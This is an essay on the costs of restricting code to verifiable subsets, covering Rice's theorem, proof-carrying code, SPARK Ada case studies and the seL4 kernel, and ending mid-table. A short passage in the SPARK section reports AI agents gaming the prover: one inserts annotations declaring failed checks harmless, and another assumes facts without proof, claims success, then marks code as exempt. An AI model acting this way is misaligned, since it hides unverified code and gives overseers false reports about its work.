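# What restricting code to verifiable subsets has cost in practice, and what it implies for AI outputs

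## What makes code checkable and what a restriction gives up

Programmers learn most of what they know about a program's behaviour by testing it on some inputs. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that covers every input. This is much easier for some code than for other code. One way to make it feasible is to write in a checkable subset, which is a part of a programming language, or a whole small language, restricted so that software called a checker can establish a stated property of every program it accepts.

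SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for aircraft and other safety-critical systems, works this way. So do eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel, and several languages for smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). The operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert come with long proofs about their code. Some researchers now want to hold AI systems to a similar standard, so that a model's code runs only after a checker has accepted it. The experience of human programmers is the obvious guide to what this would give up, though AI models have lately begun to write the proofs as well.

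### A loop with no fixed length

This program finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, a and b, by subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal:

```
while a ≠ b:
    if a > b:  a = a − b
    else:      b = b − a
return a
```

The loop runs twice for 12 and 18, and 999,999 times for 1 and 1,000,000. It runs forever for 0 and 5, because subtracting zero changes nothing.

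Suppose a checker has to establish that the program always finishes when both numbers are above zero. Running the program can't establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs to try, and a run that is still going after an hour could be either slow or endless. A person can prove it by noticing that both numbers stay positive under this subtraction, so every pass lowers a + b by at least one, and a sum of positive numbers can't keep falling forever. But the sum a + b appears nowhere in the program, so somebody has to think of it.

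If the first line becomes "repeat at most 1,000 times, while a ≠ b", the loop clearly stops, and a checker that has to establish something else about it can work through the passes one by one. But the pair 1 and 5,000 no longer gets an answer. A limit of 2³² passes would cover every pair of 32-bit numbers, but a guarantee of stopping within four billion passes is of little use, and no checker will work through them individually. The better repair is to divide and keep the remainder instead of subtracting, which takes fewer than 50 passes for any 32-bit pair. The user then loses nothing to the restriction, but only because the programmer knew a faster algorithm and why it was fast.

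### Rice's theorem and three ways around it

A cleverer checker would not remove the difficulty. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if a property concerns a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. (Norrish, in *Mechanised Computability Theory*, later put this theorem through a proof checker too.)

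The proof is short. Suppose a program D decides such a property. A program that loops forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. Say it lacks it; if not, run the argument on the opposite property. Pick some program Y that has it. Now take any program Q and any input x, and build a new program R that first runs Q on x, throws the result away, and then does whatever Y does. If Q halts on x, R behaves exactly like Y and has the property. If Q never halts on x, R never gets past its first step, so it behaves like the endless loop and lacks the property. Anyone with D could therefore find out whether Q halts on x, and Alan Turing had already shown that no program can do that in general. (If one could, somebody could write a program that asks whether it will itself halt and then does the opposite.)

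Strictly, the theorem covers only properties of a program's inputs and outputs, but the same construction extends the result to memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to access. In this case, R simulates Q on x and then writes to a forbidden address. Real computers have finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but this helps little because one kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² states.

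So for an unrestricted language no checker can be fully automatic, sound and free of false rejections at once. A sound checker never accepts a program that lacks the property. A false rejection is a program that has the property but that the checker refuses. Designers who insist on soundness have three ways out:

1. Restrict the language until the property is easy to decide, as with the bounded loop.
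2. Demand a proof from the programmer, and leave the machine only the job of checking it. People write such proofs step by step in a proof assistant (Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are the best known), or hand the routine parts to an automatic prover, software that tries to settle logical formulas without human steps.
3. Keep the language and reject some good programs.

Restricting the language is similar to using a checker that rejects some good programs, because the programs that any checker accepts also form a restricted language. The two differ in whether a programmer can tell in advance which programs will be accepted.

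Restricting the language doesn't remove the need for a proof either. Veldhuizen's *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* (2006) considers languages that "capture" a property, meaning that every program in the language has the property and every program with the property has an equivalent there. Translating an ordinary program into such a language, by steps that provably preserve its meaning, is at least as hard as proving that the original has the property. If the property is undecidable, no automatic translator can do this in general. Veldhuizen suggests that the difference between writing a proof and using a restricted language may be partly social, because formal proof intimidates programmers, while fitting a program into a restricted language can feel like a puzzle. The remainder version of the divisor program fits the puzzle description fairly well.

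### Specifications and what a proof rests on

A specification states precisely what a program must do or must never do, and writing one is harder than it sounds. For example, requiring only that a sorting routine's output be in ascending order would allow a routine that always returns an empty list. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of the computer scientist George Necula, warns that a proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof because it gives people false confidence.

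Specifications can be roughly ranked by how much they require of a program. Memory safety is near the bottom, and one definition of it serves every program in a language. Next come termination and the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero. Above those are requirements specific to one system, such as that a driver always releases a lock it has taken. At the top is functional correctness, which means that a program does everything its specification says. The divisor program's specification needs only one sentence, saying that the result divides both inputs and no larger number does, while a compiler's has to define the meaning of both the source and target languages.

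The ladder does not rank every property people care about. For example, an encryption routine can be functionally correct and still leak its key through the time it takes to run.

A proof also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proved property to hold on the actual machine. This includes the checker, the specification, the model of the hardware, and any unproved code that the program calls. The checker will reject a mistaken proof, but no similar check catches mistakes in the trusted base, so people who build these systems try hard to keep the checker small.

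### Proof-carrying code

A very small checker is enough for some useful jobs. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code for an operating-system kernel that receives machine code from an untrusted producer. The code comes with a proof that the receiver checks before running the code, so nobody has to trust the producer.

The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. It has three parts: a precondition, which describes the registers and memory when the kernel calls the code; a set of proof rules; and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program is safe. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. Each instruction that reads memory adds the condition "this address is readable", each one that writes adds "this address is writable", and each branch splits the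 formula into one case per outcome.

In Necula and Lee's worked example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a client may change its data word only if the tag is not zero. For a seven-instruction client that adds one to the data word, the formula reduces to the claim that, given the precondition, both words are readable and, if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. The client's author proves it and ships the proof with the code. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If someone altered the code in transit, the formula will very probably be different and the proof will no longer fit, but if the proof still fits, the altered code is safe too.

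Checking a formal proof takes much less work than finding one. Each step in the proof applies one rule from a fixed set, so the checker only has to confirm each step in turn. Finding the proof requires choosing the steps, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. The general problem of finding such proofs is undecidable. The programmer is also better placed to find a proof than the program's recipient, since the programmer presumably had some reason to think the code was safe.

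Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C. They tried it on four packet filters, small routines of 8 to 47 instructions that decide which incoming network packets a program receives. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, thousands of times less. The proofs were about three times the size of the code.

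In return, the filters needed no safety checks while running. They were about ten times as fast as filters for the BSD Packet Filter, the interpreter from which eBPF descends, and about 25% faster than machine code with memory checks inserted. For one filter, the time saved over the interpreter made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the university network used for the measurements.

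The four filters were easy programs with no loops, and memory safety is a modest property. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction checksum routine that did have a loop, and they had to write its loop invariant by hand. A loop invariant is a statement that holds at the start of every pass through the loop, such as "both numbers are above zero" in the divisor program. Necula and Lee considered the need for invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. The finished routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version.

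A producer who can't find a proof can insert extra checks that run with the program. These make the formula easier to prove but slow the program down.

### What terminating languages leave out

That fallback can make any program memory-safe, because the program tests every address before using it and stops if the test fails. A memory-safe language therefore need not give up any computations, only speed, but a language that guarantees termination must give up some.

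In *System T of Higher-Order Recursion*, a chapter of a textbook on programming languages, Robert Harper examines a language in which the only way to repeat anything is to count down from a number, one at a time. Every program in it finishes. The language can still express Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that its value at 4 and 2 is roughly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, but a proof of only a few lines shows that it cannot express its own interpreter.

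Every program can be numbered, since a source file is already a string of digits to the computer. If the language contained an interpreter, eval(p, x), that returns the result of program number p on input x, it would also contain the program D(x) = eval(x, x) + 1. D has a number too, d. Running D on d gives D(d) = eval(d, d) + 1, and eval(d, d) is D(d), so D(d) = D(d) + 1. But every program in the language finishes, so D(d) is a definite number, and no number is one more than itself. The language therefore doesn't contain the interpreter, even though the interpreter always terminates. In an unrestricted language the same construction causes no contradiction, because D runs forever when applied to its own number.

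The argument works for any language in which every program terminates, provided that programs are coded as numbers or as plain syntax trees. A commenter on Andrej Bauer's blog *Mathematics and Computation* (2016) pointed out this assumption, which textbooks usually leave unstated.

Even when a terminating language can express a function, the program may be extremely long. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967. *System PCF of Recursive Functions*, a later chapter of Harper's book, states that for any terminating language and any blow-up factor, even 2 to the power 2ⁿ, there is a function whose shortest program in that language is larger by that factor than its shortest program in an unrestricted language. This happens because a terminating language makes the programmer build the proof of termination into the code, whereas in an unrestricted language the proof can stay outside it.

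Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, gives an example of a proof that stays outside the restricted subset. It uses a very short program that searches through everything a formal system can prove until it finds a statement of a certain form. The program halts if the system can prove such a statement, however long the search takes, and a longer search doesn't require a longer program.

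Much weaker languages show the same effect. Veldhuizen gives the example of regular expressions, which describe patterns for text search. For some patterns that a C program can recognise, an equivalent regular expression would have to be 10¹⁰⁰ times as long as the program.

This loss matters little to working programmers, because nobody wants a program whose running time outgrows every bound they could write down.

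Software that works out the load on a steel beam, or picks the next process for a kernel to run, has to finish in reasonable time, and its author can usually name a limit. A loop that counts down from 2⁶⁴ and stops at zero would run for more than 500 years at a billion passes a second, so adding such a counter to an ordinary program changes nothing a user could notice.

McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, turns this into a general method. A terminating language can describe any computation and run it for a limited number of steps, and the user can raise the limit as often as they like. The language gives up only the guarantee that a run will produce an answer. Some programs still can't be proved to terminate within the language, notably its own evaluator. Servers are meant to run forever, so they need separate treatment. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*,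 proposed using types to separate finite data from potentially infinite "codata".

The everyday losses are more mundane. Harper's example is the greatest common divisor again: in System T the subtraction version is possible but painful to write, and slower than it should be, because somewhere inside it a timer has to tick down by ones. Four common idioms cause most of the trouble in practical checkable subsets:

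- Pointer sharing gives two names to one piece of memory. A write through one name can then invalidate whatever the checker had established about the other. Even the precondition for Necula and Lee's packet filters includes a clause that the packet and the filter's scratch memory do not overlap.
- Recursion, in which a function calls itself, uses more memory with each nested call, so a checker needs a limit on the depth.
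- Dynamic dispatch leaves the choice of which function to call until the program is running. The property has to hold for every function that the program might choose.
- Unbounded loops need an invariant, and usually a person to think of it.

Many checkable subsets let programmers step outside them in permitted ways, such as the blocks marked "unsafe" in Rust or the kernel helper functions that eBPF programs may call. This restores idioms that the subset excludes, but the code outside the subset joins the trusted base, the code that is assumed to be correct rather than checked.

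Making code checkable involves tradeoffs in five areas. The first is expressivity, since a subset excludes some programs and idioms and makes others long-winded. The second is writing and specifying, which means fitting a program into the subset and stating precisely what it should do. The third is proving, the work of finding the proof, whether by people, automatic provers or AI models. The usual measure of this work, a crude one, is the proof-to-code ratio, which is lines of proof divided by lines of the program proved. The fourth is running speed, which can go either way because inserted checks slow a program down, while a proof can make them unnecessary. The fifth is upkeep, the work needed each time the program changes and the old proof no longer fits.

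## SPARK Ada: contracts and automatic proof in a restricted language

SPARK combines two of the ways around Rice's theorem. Its designers restricted the language, and programmers add annotations that let an automatic prover do most of the remaining proof work. A team at the University of Southampton began the design in the mid-1980s to make proof practical for safety-critical software. They started from Ada because it already had strict types and separated a module's interface from its code. A checker, now called GNATprove, analyses the source before an ordinary Ada compiler turns it into machine code. AdaCore sells the tools, and much of the published evidence on SPARK's costs comes from AdaCore, from Praxis (which sold SPARK earlier), or from their customers.

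### What SPARK leaves out of Ada

In most languages a function can change other variables as well as return a value. *A Practical Introduction to Formal Development and Verification of High-Assurance Software* (Brosgol and Rogers, 2019) gives the example of a function that adds one to a counter and returns the new count. If the counter starts at zero and a program subtracts one call from another, the answer is −1 when the left call runs first and 1 when the right call does. Ada leaves the order to the compiler, so a checker would have to consider both. SPARK functions may not change any variable outside themselves, so the programmer must rewrite the counter as a procedure and call it on two separate lines, which fixes the order. A function call in a proof can then stand only for a value, as it would in mathematics.

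SPARK also forbids harmful aliasing, in which two names refer to the same piece of memory. Suppose a procedure has a parameter P and also reads a global variable G, and a caller passes G as P. Assigning to P changes G immediately if the compiler passed G itself, but not if it passed a copy. SPARK rejects such calls, so the checker can assume that assigning to one variable leaves all the others unchanged.

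Pointers are the worst source of aliasing, because any two of them might hold the same address. SPARK had no pointers until 2019. It now allows them under an ownership rule like Rust's. Only one pointer at a time may give access to an object, and assigning that pointer to another variable transfers that access. The checker can then treat a pointer as an ordinary value that may be missing. Programmers can build lists and trees this way, but not doubly linked lists, which need two pointers to each element.

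SPARK also leaves out goto statements and exception handlers, which let a program jump out of the path a checker is following. Early versions excluded recursion and generic code too, but later versions allow both.

### From contract to proof

The following function returns the largest of 100 integers. The part after "with Post" is its contract.

```
type Readings is array (1 .. 100) of Integer;

function Largest (A : Readings) return Integer
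  with Post =>
    (for all  I in A'Range => Largest'Result >= A (I)) and
    (for some I in A'Range => Largest'Result  = A (I));

function Largest (A : Readings) return Integer is
   Best : Integer := A (1);
begin
   for K in 2 .. 100 loop
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all  I in 1 .. K - 1 => Best >= A (I));
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for some I in 1 .. K - 1 => Best  = A (I));
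      if A (K) > Best then
         Best := A (K);
      end if;
   end loop;
   return Best;
end Largest;
```

A contract can have a precondition, which callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine must satisfy when it returns. This function needs only a postcondition. The postcondition's second line is easy to forget, but without it a function that always returned the largest possible integer would satisfy the contract.

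GNATprove starts with flow analysis, which tracks how data move through the code. Here it confirms that Best has a value before anything reads it, and that the result depends only on A. It then generates proof obligations, which are formulas that must all be true for the function to be safe and meet its contract. Some obligations come from the contract and others from the language itself, which requires, for example, that K lie between 1 and 100 whenever the code reads A (K). The loop's range guarantees this.

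The loop is the hard part. GNATprove can write out the passes of a simple loop one after another, but according to AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* it does this for at most 20 passes, and this loop has 99. Without the two invariants, the tool would have no useful information about Best after the loop. With them, the problem splits into three steps:

1. On the first pass, K is 2 and Best is A (1), so both invariants hold.
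2. Suppose they hold at the start of some pass. If A (K) is larger than Best, the code copies it into Best, which now exceeds everything before it. Otherwise Best was already at least as large as A (K). Either way, the invariants hold for the next value of K.
3. After the pass with K = 100, the same reasoning covers all 100 items, and this is the postcondition.

Automatic provers can settle all of these, and Brosgol and Rogers prove a very similar function this way. Finding the invariants is harder for people. AdaCore's *GNATprove Tips and Tricks* (2014) describes it as one of the main difficulties for beginners and one of the topics that take the most time in the company's training courses.

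GNATprove checks one routine at a time. When one routine calls another, the tool normally relies on the called routine's contract and ignores its code. This keeps the formulas small, but the contract has to state everything that callers need. Brosgol and Rogers illustrate this with a procedure that overwrites one character of a string. If its postcondition describes only that character, and a caller changes the second letter of "ABCDE" to Z, GNATprove can prove that the second letter is Z but not that the string is "AZCDE".

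When the prover fails on an obligation, the programmer has to work out why. The code may be wrong, in which case the tool can sometimes supply input values that break it. A contract or an invariant may be too weak. Or everything may be correct but the prover can't find the proof, which is a false rejection. The usual remedy is to add intermediate assertions, which let the prover take several short steps instead of one long one.

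Sometimes this isn't enough, and the programmer writes ghost code, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler deletes. For example, a prover may have established that each item in a list is no larger than the next, yet fail to prove that the first is no larger than the last, because that requires induction. The programmer can add a ghost loop whose only purpose is to carry an invariant, which extends the fact from neighbours to items two apart, then three apart, and so on.

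Proving one SPARK library of red-black trees, which are self-balancing search trees, took contracts twice as long as the library's code and ghost code five times as long. Such proofs are also fragile, because often only one of GNATprove's several provers can settle a given obligation, and a new version of that prover may fail on it.

### Choosing how much to prove

Most SPARK users don't attempt full functional correctness. Dross, Foliard and colleagues (2019), in *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, describe five levels that AdaCore and the French defence company Thales defined together:

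| Level | What the checker establishes |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset |
| Bronze | The program never reads a variable that has no value yet, and data flow as intended |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflow, division by zero or an index outside an array |
| Gold | Chosen properties, for example that a lift never moves with its doors open |
| Platinum | Full functional correctness |

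Silver is the usual target. The tools generate its proof obligations from the code, so nobody has to write a full specification first, though some routines still need preconditions or invariants. Altran UK, the engineering firm that inherited Praxis's work, aims for at least Silver on all but its least critical software. It considers Gold where a property is easy to prove and hard to test, and keeps Platinum for systems in the top two of four safety grades.

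### SHOLIS: proof compared with testing

The most informative industrial data come from SHOLIS, a system that warns the crews of British naval ships when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to land or take off. Praxis wrote the software in the 1990s. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports how many faults each activity found and how much effort it took.

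The engineers specified the system in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved about 150 properties of the specification, for instance that no operation contradicted itself. These proofs, done largely by hand, ran to some 500 pages. For the code, the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations, 5,900 of them about run-time errors and 3,100 about functional and safety properties. The automatic tool proved 6,800 of them. Engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive prover and justified a few informally. The program had 27,000 lines of Ada, 20,000 lines of proof annotations and 54,000 lines of flow annotations, although most of the flow annotations weren't needed for proof.

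Producing the proofs took 7% of the project's 19 person-years, or about 16 person-months. Proving the specification found by far the most faults per day of effort, followed by system testing. Proving the code also found more faults per day than unit testing, even though much of the unit testing had been done first and had removed the easier faults. In one comparison, two teams that had already formally reviewed the specification worked from it over the same period with similar effort. The team proving the specification found 50 faults in it, while the team writing test cases from it found four.

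King and colleagues attribute this to close reading, because nobody can prove something about an operation without understanding exactly what it does. In some cases the proof would have succeeded, but the engineer noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour. Proof on SHOLIS therefore helped partly because it made skilled people read very carefully, and that benefit might be lost if a machine writes the proof.

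The code proofs mostly found obscure run-time errors, but they also exposed a path through the program that broke a safety-related invariant. A developer then went to the test installation, pressed a few buttons and put the system into a clearly invalid state.

The comparison counts writing the proof annotations as part of the proof work, but not writing the Z specification, which Praxis would have produced anyway. A firm that doesn't normally write formal specifications would have to do that work too. King and colleagues didn't compare how serious the faults were, and they concede that 330 faults from one project can't settle the question. Three of the four researchers worked for Praxis. Testing found errors in two small but critical calculations where the SPARK tools couldn't analyze rounding precisely. Full contracts became unmanageable near the top of the program, where the postcondition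 of the main scheduler would have run to thousands of lines, so the team proved only selected properties there.

### Savings claimed by vendors and customers

The largest savings claims concern the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, whose main flight software has about 200,000 lines. *SPARK*, a sales brochure from the vendor Praxis Critical Systems, repeats Lockheed's figures: code quality ten times better than industry norms for the most critical class of avionics software, productivity four times that of earlier comparable programs, and development costs half of those typical for software that isn't safety-critical. Praxis doesn't identify the earlier programs or explain how the norms were calculated. Lockheed had also changed how it wrote requirements and designs, and it introduced SPARK only partway through, so the figures describe the whole process and can't show how much the language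 contributed.

The brochure's better evidence is a review of all the aircraft's software, which another company, AeroSystems International, carried out after certification. The SPARK code had a tenth as many remaining errors as the Ada code, which had a tenth as many as the C code. Lockheed hadn't used SPARK's proof tools, so the restricted language and the simpler analysis seem to have been valuable by themselves. But the programs did different jobs, and Praxis gives no error counts.

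Other projects show that SPARK works at scale but provide less evidence of its cost. Tokeneer, a biometric access-control system, demonstrated for the US National Security Agency that formal methods were practical, and it reached Platinum. Britain's air-traffic controllers have used iFACTS, which predicts aircraft paths and conflicts, since 2011. It has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK and over 120,000 proof obligations for the absence of run-time errors.

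The trials at Thales are more useful for judging the effort involved, partly because Dross and colleagues, who include staff of AdaCore, Altran and Thales, report the failures too. In one trial, engineers had five person-days to bring about 300,000 lines of existing Ada into the SPARK subset, and didn't finish because there was so much code. Pointers were the most prominent feature they had to replace. In another, they worked on 7,000 lines of a control system that consisted of simple state machines. They brought the code to Silver in less than a day, added contracts for its safety logic in less than another day, and then proved them with little difficulty.

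A third trial concerned a numerical routine of fewer than ten lines. An experienced engineer set up a test environment for it in under an hour, but writing contracts took roughly ten times as long, and the contract was about as long as the code. The first version of the contract was also false, because it required a time value to increase, and adding a small amount to a very large floating-point number can leave it unchanged. Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical code in the near future.

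### NVIDIA and running speed

The chip maker NVIDIA tried SPARK at the end of 2018. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* reports that a small team converted nearly all of two C programs in three months. One was the root of trust for several security processors, the code their other protections depend on. By mid-2022 NVIDIA had more than fifty trained developers, up from five at the end of the trial, and was shipping SPARK in graphics-card firmware and boot code. It later chose Ada and SPARK for DriveOS, its operating system for cars. AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK* describes a development process that NVIDIA and AdaCore have published so that carmakers and suppliers can copy it.

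One NVIDIA manager had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but afterwards called the actual delay "a minor annoyance", provided that teams applied SPARK to small, isolated components. The trial team judged that better security and cheaper verification made up for the effort of learning the language. Both statements appear without figures in a vendor's case study. NVIDIA's continued use of SPARK over several years is stronger evidence, since the company would presumably have stopped if it had found the costs too high.

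SPARK code should run about as fast as C. The compiler deletes the ghost code, and engineers can switch off Ada's run-time checks once the proofs are complete. An NVIDIA engineer who compared new SPARK modules with equivalent C ones found almost identical machine code and no difference in speed, though AdaCore publishes no benchmark. On SHOLIS, switching off the checks made the program fast enough, even though the team had disabled the compiler's optimiser because of a bug. The team did reject writing functions that return whole new data structures, a style that suits proof, because the copying took too much time and memory.

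### An independent account: the Munich glider

*Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (Becker, Regnath and Chakraborty, 2017) describes software written at the Technical University of Munich for a glider that is carried into the stratosphere by a weather balloon and flies back autonomously. The researchers had no product to sell. In three months they proved 88% of the proof obligations for the 6,750-line application, and they thought most of the rest could be fixed. Checks for floating-point overflow made up 21% of all obligations but took 65% of the analysis time. SPARK still banned pointers at the time, which forced them to use plain Ada for much of the memory-card software.

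They found verification mostly automatic, but they also found ways it could miss real errors. In one case, GNATprove wrongly reported that a line clearing an array could fail, and a developer marked the report as a false alarm. GNATprove checks each line on the assumption that everything before it succeeded. Because it had concluded that execution could never get past the array line, it treated all the later code as unreachable and reported no errors there. One of those later lines took five bytes from the GPS data where a function required exactly four, and would have crashed every time it ran.

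Another error came from the trusted base. The proofs assumed that the processor could handle extremely small numbers. It could, but a support library had the wrong setting, so the program sometimes failed when the glider sat still on the ground. AdaCore later fixed both the array problem and the library.

### Language models writing SPARK

Much of the work of using SPARK is writing annotations, and language models have recently become much better at it. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, deleted invariants and assertions from 16 proved programs to make 71 test cases, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to restore them. Across five experiments with up to 12 attempts each, it solved 36 cases in total, and the best single experiment solved 26. It solved all seven cases missing only one assertion, but only 5 of the 14 missing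 every annotation.

A year later, agents could write the whole program. In AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), product manager Tony Aiello describes asking an agent to translate part of a drone-control system from C++ to SPARK. It quickly produced about a thousand lines of working code but failed to prove them free of run-time errors. It had copied C++'s unrestricted number types, so nothing ruled out overflow, and had put five nested loops into one routine. It had also copied bugs that no prover could have accepted, including one that gave a camera's view a negative width. Aiello spent a couple of weeks, part-time, guiding the agent through most of the proof and wrote the lessons into an instruction file. With a first draft of that file, the agent completed the proof by itself.

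Agents can also help maintain proofs. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes a seven-year-old proof about memory operations that newer provers no longer accepted, although the code was still correct. Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, had put off the repair because it would have taken several days, but an agent did it in about an hour.

The largest trial comes from the German security company secunet, which uses SPARK. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how agents wrote about 76,000 lines of security software, including encryption routines and network protocols. The collection, which also includes a hash table written by a person, generated 49,280 proof obligations, all now proved. Most of the modules reach only Silver. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about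 six weeks for a comparable program and proof. That is a factor of 40, or about 20 after counting review and work on instruction files. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative, and it doesn't count the agent's running time. Still, the computing for three modules cost only €150, and the saving would be large even if the estimate were off several-fold.

The agents also tried to get around the checker. Aiello's agent, unable to prove its code, filled it with annotations declaring the failed checks harmless. One of Philipp's agents used a SPARK statement that makes the prover assume a fact without proof, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking sections of code as exempt from checking. Philipp couldn't ban these exemptions too, because code that uses the network needs them, so a person has to review each one.

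## seL4: proof by hand of an operating-system kernel

Most SPARK users prove only that a program has no run-time errors, and automatic provers handle most of those proofs. The seL4 team, at the Australian institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales, wanted to prove the full functional correctness of about 8,700 lines of pointer-heavy C. They wrote nearly all of the proof by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle and finished it in July 2009.

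A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the computer from its bugs. A microkernel contains only the functions that need this control. It has about 10,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Device drivers, file systems and network software run as ordinary programs, and the microkernel isolates them from one another. In seL4, a program can use an object such as a page of memory only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable token that grants particular rights. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, reports that the carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024.

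### From specification to machine code

The team described the kernel at several levels of detail and proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the higher one allows. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, illustrate the levels with the scheduler, which decides what runs next:

1. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
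2. The executable specification makes it search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first thread that is ready. A tool generated this level from a prototype in the functional language Haskell, which the kernel's designers could run on a simulator.
3. The C code does the same search with linked lists, pointers and fixed-size machine words. Programmers wrote it by hand, for speed.
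4. The binary is the machine code that the compiler produces from the C.

The abstract scheduler permits several outcomes, and the executable scheduler always produces one of them, so refinement holds. Refinement would fail if the executable scheduler picked a blocked thread.

To prove refinement for every possible run, the team used forward simulation. They defined a relation R that holds when a state of the detailed kernel matches a state of the abstract one. For each operation, they had to show that if s matches σ and the detailed kernel can go from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can go from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. Since the initial states match, by induction the two kernels stay matched for any number of steps. Refinement is also transitive, so the proofs between adjacent levels together show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

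The individual steps can be proved only for states that the kernel can reach. For example, the queues repeat information from the threads' records, and the search works only if the two are consistent. The team therefore proved more than 150 invariants, properties that every kernel operation must preserve. These took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof, while matching the operations to each other took 20%.

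In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, so the team had to trust the compiler, GCC. They later tried CompCert, a compiler proved correct, but got a stronger guarantee by checking GCC's output directly. One tool translates each function's machine code into logic, another translates its C code, and automatic provers show that the machine-code version refines the C version.

The team also proved security properties, including integrity, which means that a program can't change anything it has no right to change. They proved integrity for the abstract specification in 7.4 person-months, and the earlier refinement proof extended the result to the C code. They estimate that proving it directly for the C code would have taken ten times as long.

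Confidentiality was harder, because refinement doesn't always preserve it. If a specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, a scheduler that bases its choice on a secret satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality.

### What the designers gave up

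The programmers wrote seL4 in a subset of C. Its most far-reaching restriction is that a program may not take the address of a local variable. This lets the proof assume that writing through a pointer never changes a local variable. C functions often return large results through such addresses, so the programmers had to use global variables or return whole structures instead.

The subset also excludes goto statements, calls through function pointers, and switch cases that fall through to the next case. It leaves out unions, which store different types in the same memory, although the team says they could have been supported. If an expression contains two function calls, a prover must show that neither has side effects. This rule is milder than SPARK's ban.

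These restrictions are light. The programmers could still convert integers to pointers and do arithmetic on addresses, which SPARK would not have allowed. They wrote the C version in about two person-months, but keeping most of C added to the work of proving it correct.

The kernel's design changed more than its language did. If an interrupt can arrive between two steps of an operation, the first step must leave the kernel in a state that every interrupt handler can use, and every handler must leave it in a state that the second step can use. The designers avoided most of this by making the kernel run on one processor with interrupts switched off. At a few points in long operations, the kernel checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation, with any essential progress saved in the object it was working on.

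This made the kernel slow to respond in the worst case. On a 532 MHz Arm chip, Klein and colleagues calculated a safe upper limit of 481 microseconds for the delay before seL4 handles an interrupt. They thought seL4 could achieve about 60 microseconds if the code did not have to be proved, compared with 41 for the commercial system QNX. Closing the gap would take more interruption points, and each would bring new invariants that are hard to prove.

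Memory management also moved out of the kernel. After start-up, the kernel gives all free memory to the first user program, and any program that requests a kernel object must provide the memory for it. So the kernel can never run out of memory, and one program can't starve another by making the kernel use up a shared supply. This restriction was probably worth having anyway, since the later security proofs depended on it.

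Most system calls first check their arguments without changing anything, then do the work in a second phase that can't fail. This means the kernel doesn't have to undo half-finished operations, so the team didn't have to prove that it undoes them correctly.

The main limits remain in 2026. The kernel has no memory pool of its own, and the proofs cover only a single processor core. Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification*, an undated page from the research group behind the kernel, also describes interrupts as largely disabled. The group is working on a proof for a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

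Leaving so much out has made seL4 hard to use. It comes without drivers, a file system or networking. Heiser, one of its creators, says that most successful deployments have involved either the creators or companies that hired several graduates of the creators' university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 have recently begun to make it easier to use.

### Where the person-years went

Published totals for the proof range from 11 to 25 person-years, mainly because they count different things. Klein and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown:

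| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and a formal model of C | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

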